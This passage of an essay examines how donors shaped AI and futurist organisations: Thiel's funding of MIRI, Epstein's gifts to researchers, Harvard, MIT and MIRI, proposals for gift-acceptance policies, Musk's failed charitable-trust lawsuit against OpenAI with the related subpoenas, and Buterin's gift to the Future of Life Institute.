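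### DeepMind and OpenAI

The most important result of the institute's link with Thiel may have been the AI company DeepMind. Its founders wanted to build general AI, a system that could do the full range of intellectual work, when few investors took the idea seriously. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes their introduction to Thiel as a side effect of his connection with the institute. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce them to their first funder. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it became one of the leading AI laboratories.

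The introduction fitted the institute's aims at the time, because its founders had wanted somebody to build a safe superintelligence and these were capable people who meant to try. Thiel's investment also undercut the reason he had given Bailey for his donations. In 2007 he thought the horizon was too long for any company, but a few years later he was investing in one.

Altman has credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman runs the kind of company Yudkowsky now wants to stop, so the compliment may be partly a taunt, and it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Thiel was an early backer of OpenAI, which began in December 2015 with Elon Musk as a founding donor. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of Hagey's book, describes Thiel as a mentor to both Altman and Yudkowsky.

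### Two accounts of the parting

Thiel gave his fullest account of the break at the Oxford Union in January 2023. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes the passage. He recalled that the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" while adding that people should be a little careful. When he got back in touch in 2015, its people no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast. He said the institute had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite".

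Thiel's memory of the early years is partly right. His biography at Cato Unbound, a libertarian website, describes the institute as one that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", and its founders intended to build an AI. But the institute had not promised him speed, and it had been frank with its donors about the danger. Its 2007 appeal, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), offered to confront "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) describes the research Thiel was helping to fund as a programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems".

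Thiel was right that the institute had changed by 2015. Between 2013 and 2015 MIRI gave up the Summits, cut back its outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of safe AI. A donor who had enjoyed the conferences must have found it duller. But MIRI was not yet campaigning against AI, and Yudkowsky's calls to halt advanced development drew wide attention only in 2023.

As evidence for his suspicion, Thiel read part of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post about MIRI's "Death with Dignity" strategy to his Oxford audience. Yudkowsky begins the post by saying that humanity will not solve the problem of making AI safe "or even try very hard", and that the remaining task is to help people die with slightly more dignity. Thiel replied that people who would not try very hard did not deserve much dignity. He seems to have taken a complaint about humanity as an admission about MIRI. Later in the post, Yudkowsky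 defines dignity as work that improves humanity's odds of survival, however slightly, so he was still asking his readers to try.

Yudkowsky dates the decisive change in his own thinking much earlier than Thiel does. His "naturalistic awakening", in which he saw that a superintelligence might not share human morality, came by 2003, at least two years before Thiel's first gift. His despair that anyone would solve the problem in time grew later. On this account, Thiel funded people who already feared AI, and they became more afraid as the technology advanced faster than their research.

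Thiel's views changed less than the quarrel might suggest. He has worried at times about AI, and *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* quotes a lecture in which he compared its arrival to aliens landing on Earth. But he thought general AI was distant and called himself "super pro-technology". Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider* reports that he complained at a conference in November 2021 that AI safety researchers "don't actually want any of this stuff to happen anymore". On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he conceded that effective altruists were winning the argument about AI's dangers.

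He has since put the disagreement in religious terms. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him as telling the New York Times that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about existential risk "nonstop". In 2026 he called Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires", people who serve a sinister cause without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). The theology is new, but in his 2007 answer about Bill Joy he already feared a world government that suppresses technology. By 2023 Yudkowsky was close to Joy's position, which Thiel still rejected.

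### Did Thiel's money distort the institute's work?

Thiel wanted faster technology and more optimism about it, but the institute he funded became one of the best-known opponents of building advanced AI. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of capture, in which a recipient adopts the donor's opinions.

The timing weakens this evidence a little, because MIRI made its most pessimistic public statements after it had found other funders. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years from 2020. In MIRI's list, Open Philanthropy's total is almost ten times Thiel's. Staff who disagreed with Thiel in 2022 were not risking their salaries, so their frankness does not show how they would have behaved in 2008.

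The years when the institute depended on Thiel are therefore a better test. In 2009, when he and a few others supplied most of its revenue, Carl Shulman presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" for the institute at a European conference. Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at that year's Summit, which Thiel had helped to found. Thiel had said two years earlier that controlling such technologies worldwide would take a totalitarian state, so the institute would hardly have chosen a paper on arms control to please him. The institute may have censored itself on other subjects, but it did not avoid the one on which it and Thiel were most likely to disagree.

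Thiel also seems to have wanted his gifts to draw attention to a broader cause, which a recipient could do without changing its research. He told Parloff that a good gift should do some good on its own and also "draw awareness to a broader set of issues". From about 2008, his broader issue was that technology outside computing had stagnated. An institute that expected machines to surpass human intelligence was an eye-catching example of ambition, whatever it concluded about safety. This may explain why he left the researchers alone and why he felt let down when their message became a warning.

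Thiel had a greater influence on the audience for Yudkowsky's ideas. Without him, they might have spread first among academics, civil servants or the general public. Through him, they reached investors and company founders, who were unusually able to act on them and had a financial reason to do so by building AI. Some investors take a warning that AI will be immensely powerful as a reason to invest in it. This resembles the selection effect of funding, except that the donor's network selected the listeners instead of the researchers. It was not distortion in the strict sense, since nobody had to alter a conclusion.

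Thiel came to worry about the people these ideas were reaching. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a reader's summary of Hagey's book, describes a dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman about apocalyptic thinking around AI. That month OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days. If Altman was right about Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI, the ideas that worried some people inside the company had also helped to create it.

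The effect of the DeepMind introduction depends on what the company's founders would have done without it. They already intended to build general AI, and another investor might have paid for it a year or two later. That delay would have mattered to Yudkowsky, who thinks safety research needs every year it can get. It would also have been a loss for anyone who shares Thiel's view that technology moves too slowly. The institute's staff had no way to weigh this properly in 2010, when general AI looked far off and interested investors were hard to find. By the time they wanted such companies to stop, Google owned DeepMind, which no longer needed Thiel's money or the institute's goodwill.

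## Jeffrey Epstein and futurist science

Jeffrey Epstein, a New York financier, gave money to some of the AI and transhumanist groups that Thiel also funded. In June 2008 he pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution, and spent about 13 months in jail. He kept giving money to researchers until 2017. In July 2019 federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking of minors, and he died in jail a month later.

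In January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages of files on Epstein, including years of his email. Appearing in them is not evidence of a crime. In Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told NPR that his name comes up 26 times. He never met Epstein and had turned down an offer of research money from a go-between in 2010. A Columbia University blogger, who wrote *The Epstein Files*, appears because of two emails that someone else sent to a long list of people. Sisak, Caruso and Neumeister (2026) report that the FBI found no "client list" and little evidence that Epstein ran a trafficking ring for powerful men.

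### The gifts to Ben Goertzel

Ben Goertzel has worked on general AI since the 1980s, when hardly anyone would pay for it. In 2001 he was 34, had three young children and was struggling to pay the rent. Friends introduced him to Epstein, who soon gave the University of New Mexico about $100,000 to fund a one-year fellowship for him. Goertzel told The Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026) that Epstein gave "without a lot of paperwork or strings attached", and that the fellowship meant he didn't have to find a day job.

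In 2026 Goertzel published his own account of the money, reconstructed mostly from the released emails:

| Year | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $100,000 | Fellowship at the University of New Mexico |
| 2009 | About $62,000 | Six months' work on a book, a conference, a videographer |
| 2011 | $10,000 | AI research, paid through the transhumanist group Humanity Plus |
| 2013 | $50,000 | A gift through Humanity Plus, and matching funds for a Hong Kong government grant |
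| 2014 | $70,000 | Hong Kong matching funds, and an AI laboratory in Ethiopia |
| 2015 | $65,000 | Hong Kong matching funds, and longevity research |
| 2016 | $3,000 | Drinks and snacks at a conference |

These sums add up to the $360,000 total that Goertzel gives in *Goertzel vs Epstein*. He also writes that about $100,000 of it came after Epstein's 2008 sentence and the rest before, but his list shows the reverse, with the first $100,000 coming before the sentence and about $260,000 after it.

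The Hong Kong government added public money to private donations, which made Epstein's gifts there more important than their size suggests. Mycroft found in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million* that at least US$113,000 from Epstein helped Goertzel secure government grants worth about US$1.1 million.

Goertzel also asked for much more than he received. Epstein Exposed, a website that indexes the files, describes a March 2010 proposal in which Goertzel and a colleague sought $3 million for a "robotic AGI toddler". In 2015, when allegations against Epstein were in the news again, Goertzel asked for another $25,000. He wrote to Epstein that the episode might have been among "reasonably mature people who mutually consented at the time". Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

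Goertzel says Epstein never tried to control the research. Epstein was keen on IQ tests for AI systems, and Goertzel designed one, but nobody funded it. Epstein was interested in the Ethiopian laboratory largely because he wanted to issue a press release about funding AI in Africa. If Goertzel is right, Epstein's money had little effect on the science and may have had more effect on what Goertzel was willing to believe about him.

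Goertzel says that Epstein claimed to have been framed by political enemies, and that he accepted this claim without looking into it. Goertzel was going through a divorce in 2008, and his business was collapsing. He remembers only local newspapers covering the case, but The Beachcomber found 2008 reports in the New York Times, CBS News and the Guardian. One described a police account of a 14-year-old girl who said she had been paid for massages. Goertzel now says he failed to do due diligence and deeply regrets the connection.

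### How gifts bought standing

Goertzel calls Epstein's method "status by association". A scientist has no easy way to judge a financier, but can see which other scientists have taken the financier's money. Goertzel was reassured to see that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the linguist Noam Chomsky still accepted Epstein after his conviction. Goertzel did not know whether either had looked into the case. If each new recipient relies on the earlier ones, a long list of respected names can build up without anyone having checked the financier.

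Epstein spent little on this by the standards of large donors. Scientific American's *Jeffrey Epstein E-mails Reveal Depth of Ties to High-Profile Scientists* (2025) reports a 2019 estimate by Science magazine that his gifts to researchers were unlikely to have exceeded a few tens of millions of dollars. He also paid for gatherings. The California Tech's *The Mindshift Conference* (2026) describes one he hosted, whose guests included two Nobel laureates. One of them, Frances Arnold, thanked him by email and invited him to visit Caltech. She has since said that she met him only briefly.

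Epstein's contacts led him to more contacts. In 2009 the Harvard mathematician Martin Nowak told Epstein that he had joined Scientific American's board of advisers, and added, "It seems almost everyone there is a friend of yours." Scientific American's *Epstein files show a complicated relationship with science and journalism*, which quotes the email, found links between Epstein and at least six current or former advisers. None of them has faced criminal charges over those links, and the magazine's former editor says Epstein had no influence on its coverage.

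### Harvard

Epstein gave Harvard $9,179,000 between 1998 and 2007. A $6.5 million gift in 2003 made up 71 per cent of the total and helped create Nowak's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics. In 2020 Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, published the findings of an internal inquiry in *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein’s Connections to Harvard*.

Harvard President Drew Faust refused a new gift from Epstein in 2008 after a briefing on the allegations against him. In 2013 several professors asked the university to reconsider, but Michael Smith, the dean responsible, said no. He told the inquiry that such gifts would have been inconsistent with Harvard's commitment to tackling sexual assault on campus.

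Epstein kept his access anyway, visiting the Program's offices more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018, mainly to talk to prominent academics. Harvard Magazine's *Jeffrey Epstein's Harvard ties detailed in official report* (2020) recounts that the Program featured him on its Harvard website at his request, which the inquiry called "part of a larger effort to rehabilitate his image". He also encouraged other rich people to give. Fundraising staff knew this and did not discourage it, and no Harvard policy required them to. In a letter to Harvard's president, the Democratic congressman Raskin (2026) puts the gifts that Epstein arranged from the investor Leon Black at $7 million. The donors told Harvard's inquiry that they had given their own money and made their own decisions.

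The inquiry also found a conflict of interest from before the conviction. In 2005 Stephen Kosslyn, who chaired the psychology department, recommended Epstein as a visiting fellow. Epstein had no suitable qualifications, and he had given $200,000 to support Kosslyn's work. The application form had no question about such ties, and Kosslyn did not mention the gifts in his paperwork.

In 2021 Harvard barred Nowak from taking on new student advisees or leading new grants. It lifted these sanctions in 2023. After the 2026 release, a faculty panel recommended a formal investigation, and Harvard put Nowak on paid leave in February.

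In 2020, Harvard's lawyers concluded that the university had accepted nothing from Epstein after his conviction. Raskin alleges that they missed a series of later donations and calls their inquiry "at best incomplete". Harvard opened a new review in November 2025 and widened it to include donors in February 2026.

### MIT

MIT had no policy on controversial donors when it accepted ten gifts from Epstein totaling $850,000, nine of them after his conviction. MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* sets out the January 2020 findings of an investigation by the law firm Goodwin Procter. The gifts included $100,000 for Minsky's research in 2002, $225,000 for the work of Seth Lloyd, a physicist and engineer, and $525,000 for the Media Lab, which studies new technology and design.

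Epstein's later gifts began in 2012, when he gave Lloyd two sums of $50,000 to test whether MIT would still accept his money. The investigators concluded that Lloyd knew MIT might refuse and deliberately kept quiet about the conviction so that mid-level staff would process the gifts as routine. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, signed a standard thank-you letter six weeks into the job, but the investigators found no evidence that he knew who Epstein was.

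In 2013 the Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, brought in another gift, and this time three vice-presidents learnt about Epstein's conviction. They agreed to accept his money as long as the gifts stayed small and unpublicised, so that he could not use them to improve his reputation or gain influence.

The compromise failed on both counts. Epstein publicised his support anyway and claimed credit for two gifts he had not made. He visited MIT nine times between 2013 and 2017 without its senior leaders knowing. The secrecy also did not hide his donations from the audience that mattered most to him, the scientists he wanted to meet. In *Statement from Neri Oxman*, Oxman recalls Ito assuring her in 2015 that Epstein was an approved donor who wanted to make amends. MIT's approval thus reassured the next recipient. Her group received $125,000, which MIT required her to keep confidential, and this hid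 the gift from people who might have objected.

Epstein still wanted public credit. The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) reports that a trust he drew up in 2014 named MIT as a possible beneficiary. The money would have gone to student aid through "The Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund".

Ito resigned in September 2019. MIT put Lloyd on paid leave and then restricted his work for five years, but he kept his tenured post. All three vice-presidents have retired or stepped down. The investigators found that the vice-presidents had acted in good faith and broken no rule, because no relevant rule existed, but had made serious errors of judgement.

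### MIRI and the emails of October 2016

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, came into contact with Epstein's money twice. In 2009 it was the fiscal sponsor of an open-source project, lending the project its charitable status so that donors could deduct their gifts from tax. According to Yudkowsky, the project received $50,000 from Epstein and nobody at the institute noticed the name. Because the money was not for the institute itself, staff did not treat Epstein as a major donor.

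This may be the same money that Goertzel remembers as about $50,000 for his book. He also lists $2,000 for a videographer that year as a donation to the Singularity Institute. If he is right, the institute did receive a small sum directly.

The second contact came in the autumn of 2016, during MIRI's annual fundraiser. Yudkowsky's *What MIRI does, and why* (2016), an email to Epstein dated 19 October, is a pitch of more than a thousand words. Most of it explains MIRI's mathematics, such as the difficulty of proving that an AI will keep its goals when it rewrites itself. It ends by saying that MIRI expected to spend $1.6 million that year and had raised $257,000 towards a basic target of $750,000, with 12 days left. At the top is a note, apparently left in by accident, asking two colleagues to check a text for "a hedgefundish person who asked for more reading".

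Epstein asked when the fundraiser had begun, since it was still 66 per cent short. Yudkowsky replied with the dates on 20 October 2016 and suggested that some donors had heard about a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and wrongly concluded that MIRI needed less. He apologised for the delay, explaining that he had been checking with Nate Soares, the executive director. Epstein asked whether he had been "clearing my name with him". In his last email in the thread (2016), Yudkowsky answered that he was not sure what Epstein meant and that "Nate knows you're Jeffrey E." He said he ran unpublished information past Soares before sharing it.

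That line shows that Soares knew who the donor was, but not how much either man knew about the conviction. Epstein, though, evidently expected his name to need clearing.

In 2019, after Epstein's arrest, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Epstein had approached the institute three years earlier looking for groups to fund, and that MIRI had "decided against pursuing the option". The emails do not contradict this, but they show that MIRI sent a long pitch with its budget and answered a follow-up question. Readers of Bensinger's account would probably imagine a short approach and a quick refusal.

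Yudkowsky gave a fuller account after the emails came out. He wrote it from memory and his own notes, without MIRI's approval, and relied on colleagues for the later steps. By his account, Epstein asked for a call, and Yudkowsky explained the problem of making AI safe, which Epstein did not seem to follow very well. Epstein then offered $300,000. MIRI looked into whether he was "an actual bad guy" or the victim of a witch-hunt only after that offer, and it turned him down.

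The offer would have covered about three-fifths of the fundraiser's remaining shortfall, so refusing it was costly. The email thread ends before any offer or refusal, and the only evidence for either is the word of MIRI's staff. The emails show no sign that Yudkowsky adjusted the research to Epstein's tastes. He described work, much of it too abstract to flatter a financier, that MIRI had already published or was writing up.

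Yudkowsky defends the order of events, saying it did not seem worthwhile to investigate Epstein before knowing whether he would offer a significant sum. But MIRI was already forming a relationship with Epstein when it pitched to him. By the time it began its check, Epstein had had a call with a well-known researcher and received a private account of the institute's finances, and MIRI stood to lose $300,000 if it found something wrong.

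### The dispute over tainted money

The simplest argument for taking a bad person's money is that the money does good. The $300,000 would have paid for almost a fifth of MIRI's spending in 2016, whereas refusing it left the money with Epstein. Lloyd has said that supporting science was "perhaps the only good thing he did". Another argument is that it is unfair to let people return to ordinary life after a sentence but forbid them to give to charity. Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar of philanthropy, told NPR that no money is untainted and that a gift could sometimes be a kind of atonement. He thinks universities should discuss such cases in public.

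Yudkowsky also thinks that charities should not routinely investigate donors, because doing so takes up their leaders' attention and very few major donors are hiding anything like Epstein's crimes. He argues that it is more efficient for the police to investigate each donor once than for thousands of charities to do it separately.

This is a good argument against hiring private detectives, but it applies poorly to Epstein in 2016. By then the police had investigated him, a court had sentenced him, and anyone could have found this by searching for his name. Yudkowsky replies that a guilty plea alone does not convince him, because innocent people sometimes accept plea bargains. They do, and a court should care about that, but a charity needs much less certainty of guilt to refuse a gift, since the donor has no right to have it accepted.

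Opponents of taking the money say that it launders the donor's reputation. Epstein's publicist wanted a page on Harvard's website because a link there "would be very helpful", according to an email quoted by Raskin. Epstein presented himself as a patron of unconventional science, and he needed unconventional scientists to support that image. This weakens the objection that an obscure AI charity had little prestige to offer and that a donor who wanted praise would have chosen a children's hospital.

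They also say that it gives the donor access to people, which can do much more harm. Epstein gave more than $400,000 to Interlochen, an arts school in Michigan, between 1990 and 2003. White (2026), in *Investigation revealed 'devastating' reports of sexual misconduct at school supported by Epstein*, reports that two women who attended the school told investigators of sexual conduct by him. Fortune (2026) reports that he used his influence at the International Peace Institute, a think tank, to offer jobs to or obtain visa letters for at least four women in his circle. Raskin quotes emails in which young women who hoped to study at Harvard sent Epstein their application essays and CVs. When one of his victims asked whether higher education was worth it, he told her it was, especially if she found him girls there.

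Both sides could accept a gift that brought the donor no credit and no contact. MIT wanted something close to this but did not get it, partly because nobody enforced the terms and partly because Epstein had little reason to accept them. When a donor insists on meetings, visits or a press release, it shows that the gift is meant to buy them.

The strongest reason for caution is that the laboratory gets the grant while the harm falls on women whom the donor meets later, perhaps somewhere else. Even an honest director will accept too many such gifts if he or she weighs only the effects on the laboratory. The director will probably never learn of the mistake, because a particular crime is very hard to trace to a particular grant.

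### What a gift-acceptance policy requires

A gift-acceptance policy is a set of rules for deciding which gifts to take, written before any tempting offer arrives. It needs a threshold above which someone must check the donor thoroughly. If that check costs $5,000, it takes up less than 2 per cent of a $300,000 gift but costs more than a $2,000 gift is worth. Below the threshold, staff can search for the donor's name instead.

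The threshold should apply to everything a donor has given or offered, including gifts through intermediaries and to sponsored projects. Otherwise a donor can stay under it by making many small gifts. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told NPR that big universities often save their scrutiny for the largest donors, and many of Epstein's gifts were fairly small. The check should also come before the pitch, when it is easiest to say no.

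People who do not benefit from a gift should decide whether to accept it. Lloyd and Ito were raising money for their own work, and one of MIT's three vice-presidents was in charge of fundraising. This separation is harder in a small charity. In 2016, MIRI had eight full-time researchers and six operations staff, all paid from the money it raised. Such a charity could let unpaid board members decide or ask an outside organisation to review the donor.

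The policy should also rule out secret gifts. Donors can have good reasons to avoid publicity, such as not wanting a flood of requests, and a charity can respect that. But its board and the people who will spend the money should know where it comes from. If an institution insists on secrecy because the donor would embarrass it, it already has a reason to refuse the gift.

Finally, whoever decides should write down what the check found and why they accepted or refused. When Goodwin Procter asked MIT's leaders whether they had discussed Epstein at meetings in 2015, several could not remember. Yudkowsky also had difficulty remembering MIRI's refusal. A written reason also helps colleagues apply the decision. Harvard's inquiry recommended that when the university stops accepting a donor's gifts, it should formally notify fundraisers and affected academics, and tell them whether the ban is permanent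 and what contact with the donor is still acceptable.

### What the universities changed

In August 2019 Reif told academics, in a letter published by MIT News, that staff could help them check a funder. This could help someone with doubts, but it would not have stopped Lloyd, who knew about Epstein's conviction and hid it. By January 2020 MIT had added a compulsory step, in which the provost and two vice-presidents made sure that all relevant information was reviewed before MIT accepted any "reasonably significant" gift. It also set up two committees, one on the values that should guide outside funding and the other on how MIT solicits and accepts gifts. Reif also ordered better protection for whistleblowers, because staff at the Media Lab had tried and failed to warn their superiors about Epstein.

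Harvard made each school's fundraisers answer to a central vice-president. Its Gift Policy Committee began work on a guide to which gifts need review. The inquiry also recommended that the university check visiting fellows for conflicts of interest and have an independent person review doubtful candidates, which would have caught Epstein's 2005 application.

These measures mostly satisfy the first two requirements of a good policy, but they depend on each university's willingness to enforce them. Roger Ali, speaking for the Association of Fundraising Professionals, told NPR in 2026 that he had seen more awareness since the Epstein affair but no significant structural change in philanthropy. American law still has no universal system for reporting gifts to science. Reich wants private universities to be required to disclose every donor, the amount of each gift and any restrictions on it. Under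 such a rule, the Media Lab would have had to disclose Epstein's first gift in 2013, and its staff could have objected six years before the scandal broke.

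## What donors can demand after giving: Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin

Harvard and MIT tightened the checks they make before accepting a gift. Donors face a risk after giving, because a charity may change its plans years after receiving the money. Peter Thiel came to dislike what the Singularity Institute stood for, but he could only complain. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and went to court after it became a business. Vitalik Buterin gave more than ten times as much, with no conditions, to the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

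### What Musk gave and what OpenAI promised

Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. The founders wrote that it would not exist for anyone's private gain and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", meaning that anyone could use its work. Musk and Altman co-chaired it.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit, set out his payments to OpenAI in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Some news reports put the total at $44 million or $45 million. The money went first through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

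Musk says he gave OpenAI the money on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and keep its work open. His evidence is mainly the founding documents, emails and his own testimony. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it disclosed no agreement with him.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that building general AI would cost more than donors could provide, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it. He later proposed taking a majority stake or attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", and his co-founders refused. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon."

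On 20 September Musk told the others to either do something on their own or stay with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances. But in November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

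Musk stopped his quarterly payments and left the board in February 2018, but he agreed to keep donating and advising. He paid almost $10 million more in rent. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and it then moved nearly all its intellectual property and staff there. The cap was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the profits only after investors had reached it.

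Brockman's notes suggest that the founders reassured Musk about a plan they privately doubted. But Musk had been willing to consider a for-profit company under his own control, so his objection may have been partly about who would run it.

### Who may enforce a charitable trust

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property and shows that they intend the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates one, even if the hospital would have done medical research anyway, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. The difference may depend on a few words in a letter, so a donor who cares about the purpose should put it in writing before giving.

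Donors have traditionally been unable to enforce such a trust because they have given the property away, often for a tax deduction, and the trust exists to benefit the public. American law therefore left enforcement to each state's attorney general, which also protected charities from harassing lawsuits. Donors cannot take back a gift simply because they regret it, since clawbacks mostly arise when a donor goes bankrupt.

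California has gradually loosened this rule. In 1964 its supreme court let trustees and others with a "special interest" in a trust sue, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. In 2005 a California court allowed a donor to sue the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had failed to fill with anyone qualified. Since 2012 the Third Restatement of Trusts, an influential legal reference work, has listed donors among those who may sue.

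The state's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in April 2025, so the case depended on Musk's own right to sue. OpenAI argued that donors had no such right, and that Musk had given up any interest in the money by sending it through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She reasoned that the intermediaries had passed the money on as Musk recommended, and that a contrary ruling would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Rich donors often use donor-advised funds, so her ruling could matter well beyond OpenAI, although other judges do not have to follow it.

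Donors have the money and motive to pursue cases that a busy attorney general would leave alone. They may also have other motives. Musk founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023, so any ruling that held OpenAI back would also have helped xAI.

### The trial and the deadline

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring before a trial because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She indicated that she would have been inclined to block the plan if Musk's gifts had created a trust (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI completed its restructuring that October.

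The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

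Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt answered that Musk "didn't get his way", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the gifts came without conditions and that OpenAI had restructured to keep up with Google DeepMind.

The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counted from when he knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing.

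| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is "being swindled", as he later testified |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in it |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and says Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
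| August 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent only in 2023. This had some support, since no evidence suggested that Altman had told him the size of the profit limit or how much the nonprofit had transferred. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

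The jurors therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal might be hard to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

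A deadline for suing stops a donor from waiting to see whether a charity becomes valuable before complaining. But when a charity changes gradually, each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline may have passed by the time the whole change is clear. Donors who learn from Musk's defeat will watch recipients more closely and object sooner, and some will bring lawyers into a relationship that used to rely on trust.

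### The subpoenas

The lawsuit also drew in organisations that had no part in Musk's gifts. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents or testimony, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI suspected that Musk or other rivals were behind some of its critics.

Encode, a small group that campaigns for rules on AI, received a subpoena in August 2025, as did its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In *OpenAI #15*, thezvi quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy arriving as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

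Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also called having a sheriff deliver a subpoena standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Calvin had already told the San Francisco Standard that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

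Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another subpoena recipient, said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He added that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, accused OpenAI of using the subpoenas to hinder legal challenges.

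OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who funded groups that took Musk's side, since a hidden payment from a rival would affect how much weight to give their arguments. That reason does not easily justify demanding every private message about a bill. OpenAI could have asked only for the names of large donors and any contact with Musk. Answering a broad subpoena can cost a small charity more than a grant brings in, so fear of legal bills can discourage criticism much as fear of losing a donor can.

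### The gift that grew

In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Buterin a huge number of its tokens, hoping his name would give it credibility. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. According to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he then split the remaining tokens equally between CryptoRelief, which funded medical work in India, and the Future of Life Institute. The institute had shown him a plan covering all the major risks to humanity, along with work on peace and better public reasoning.

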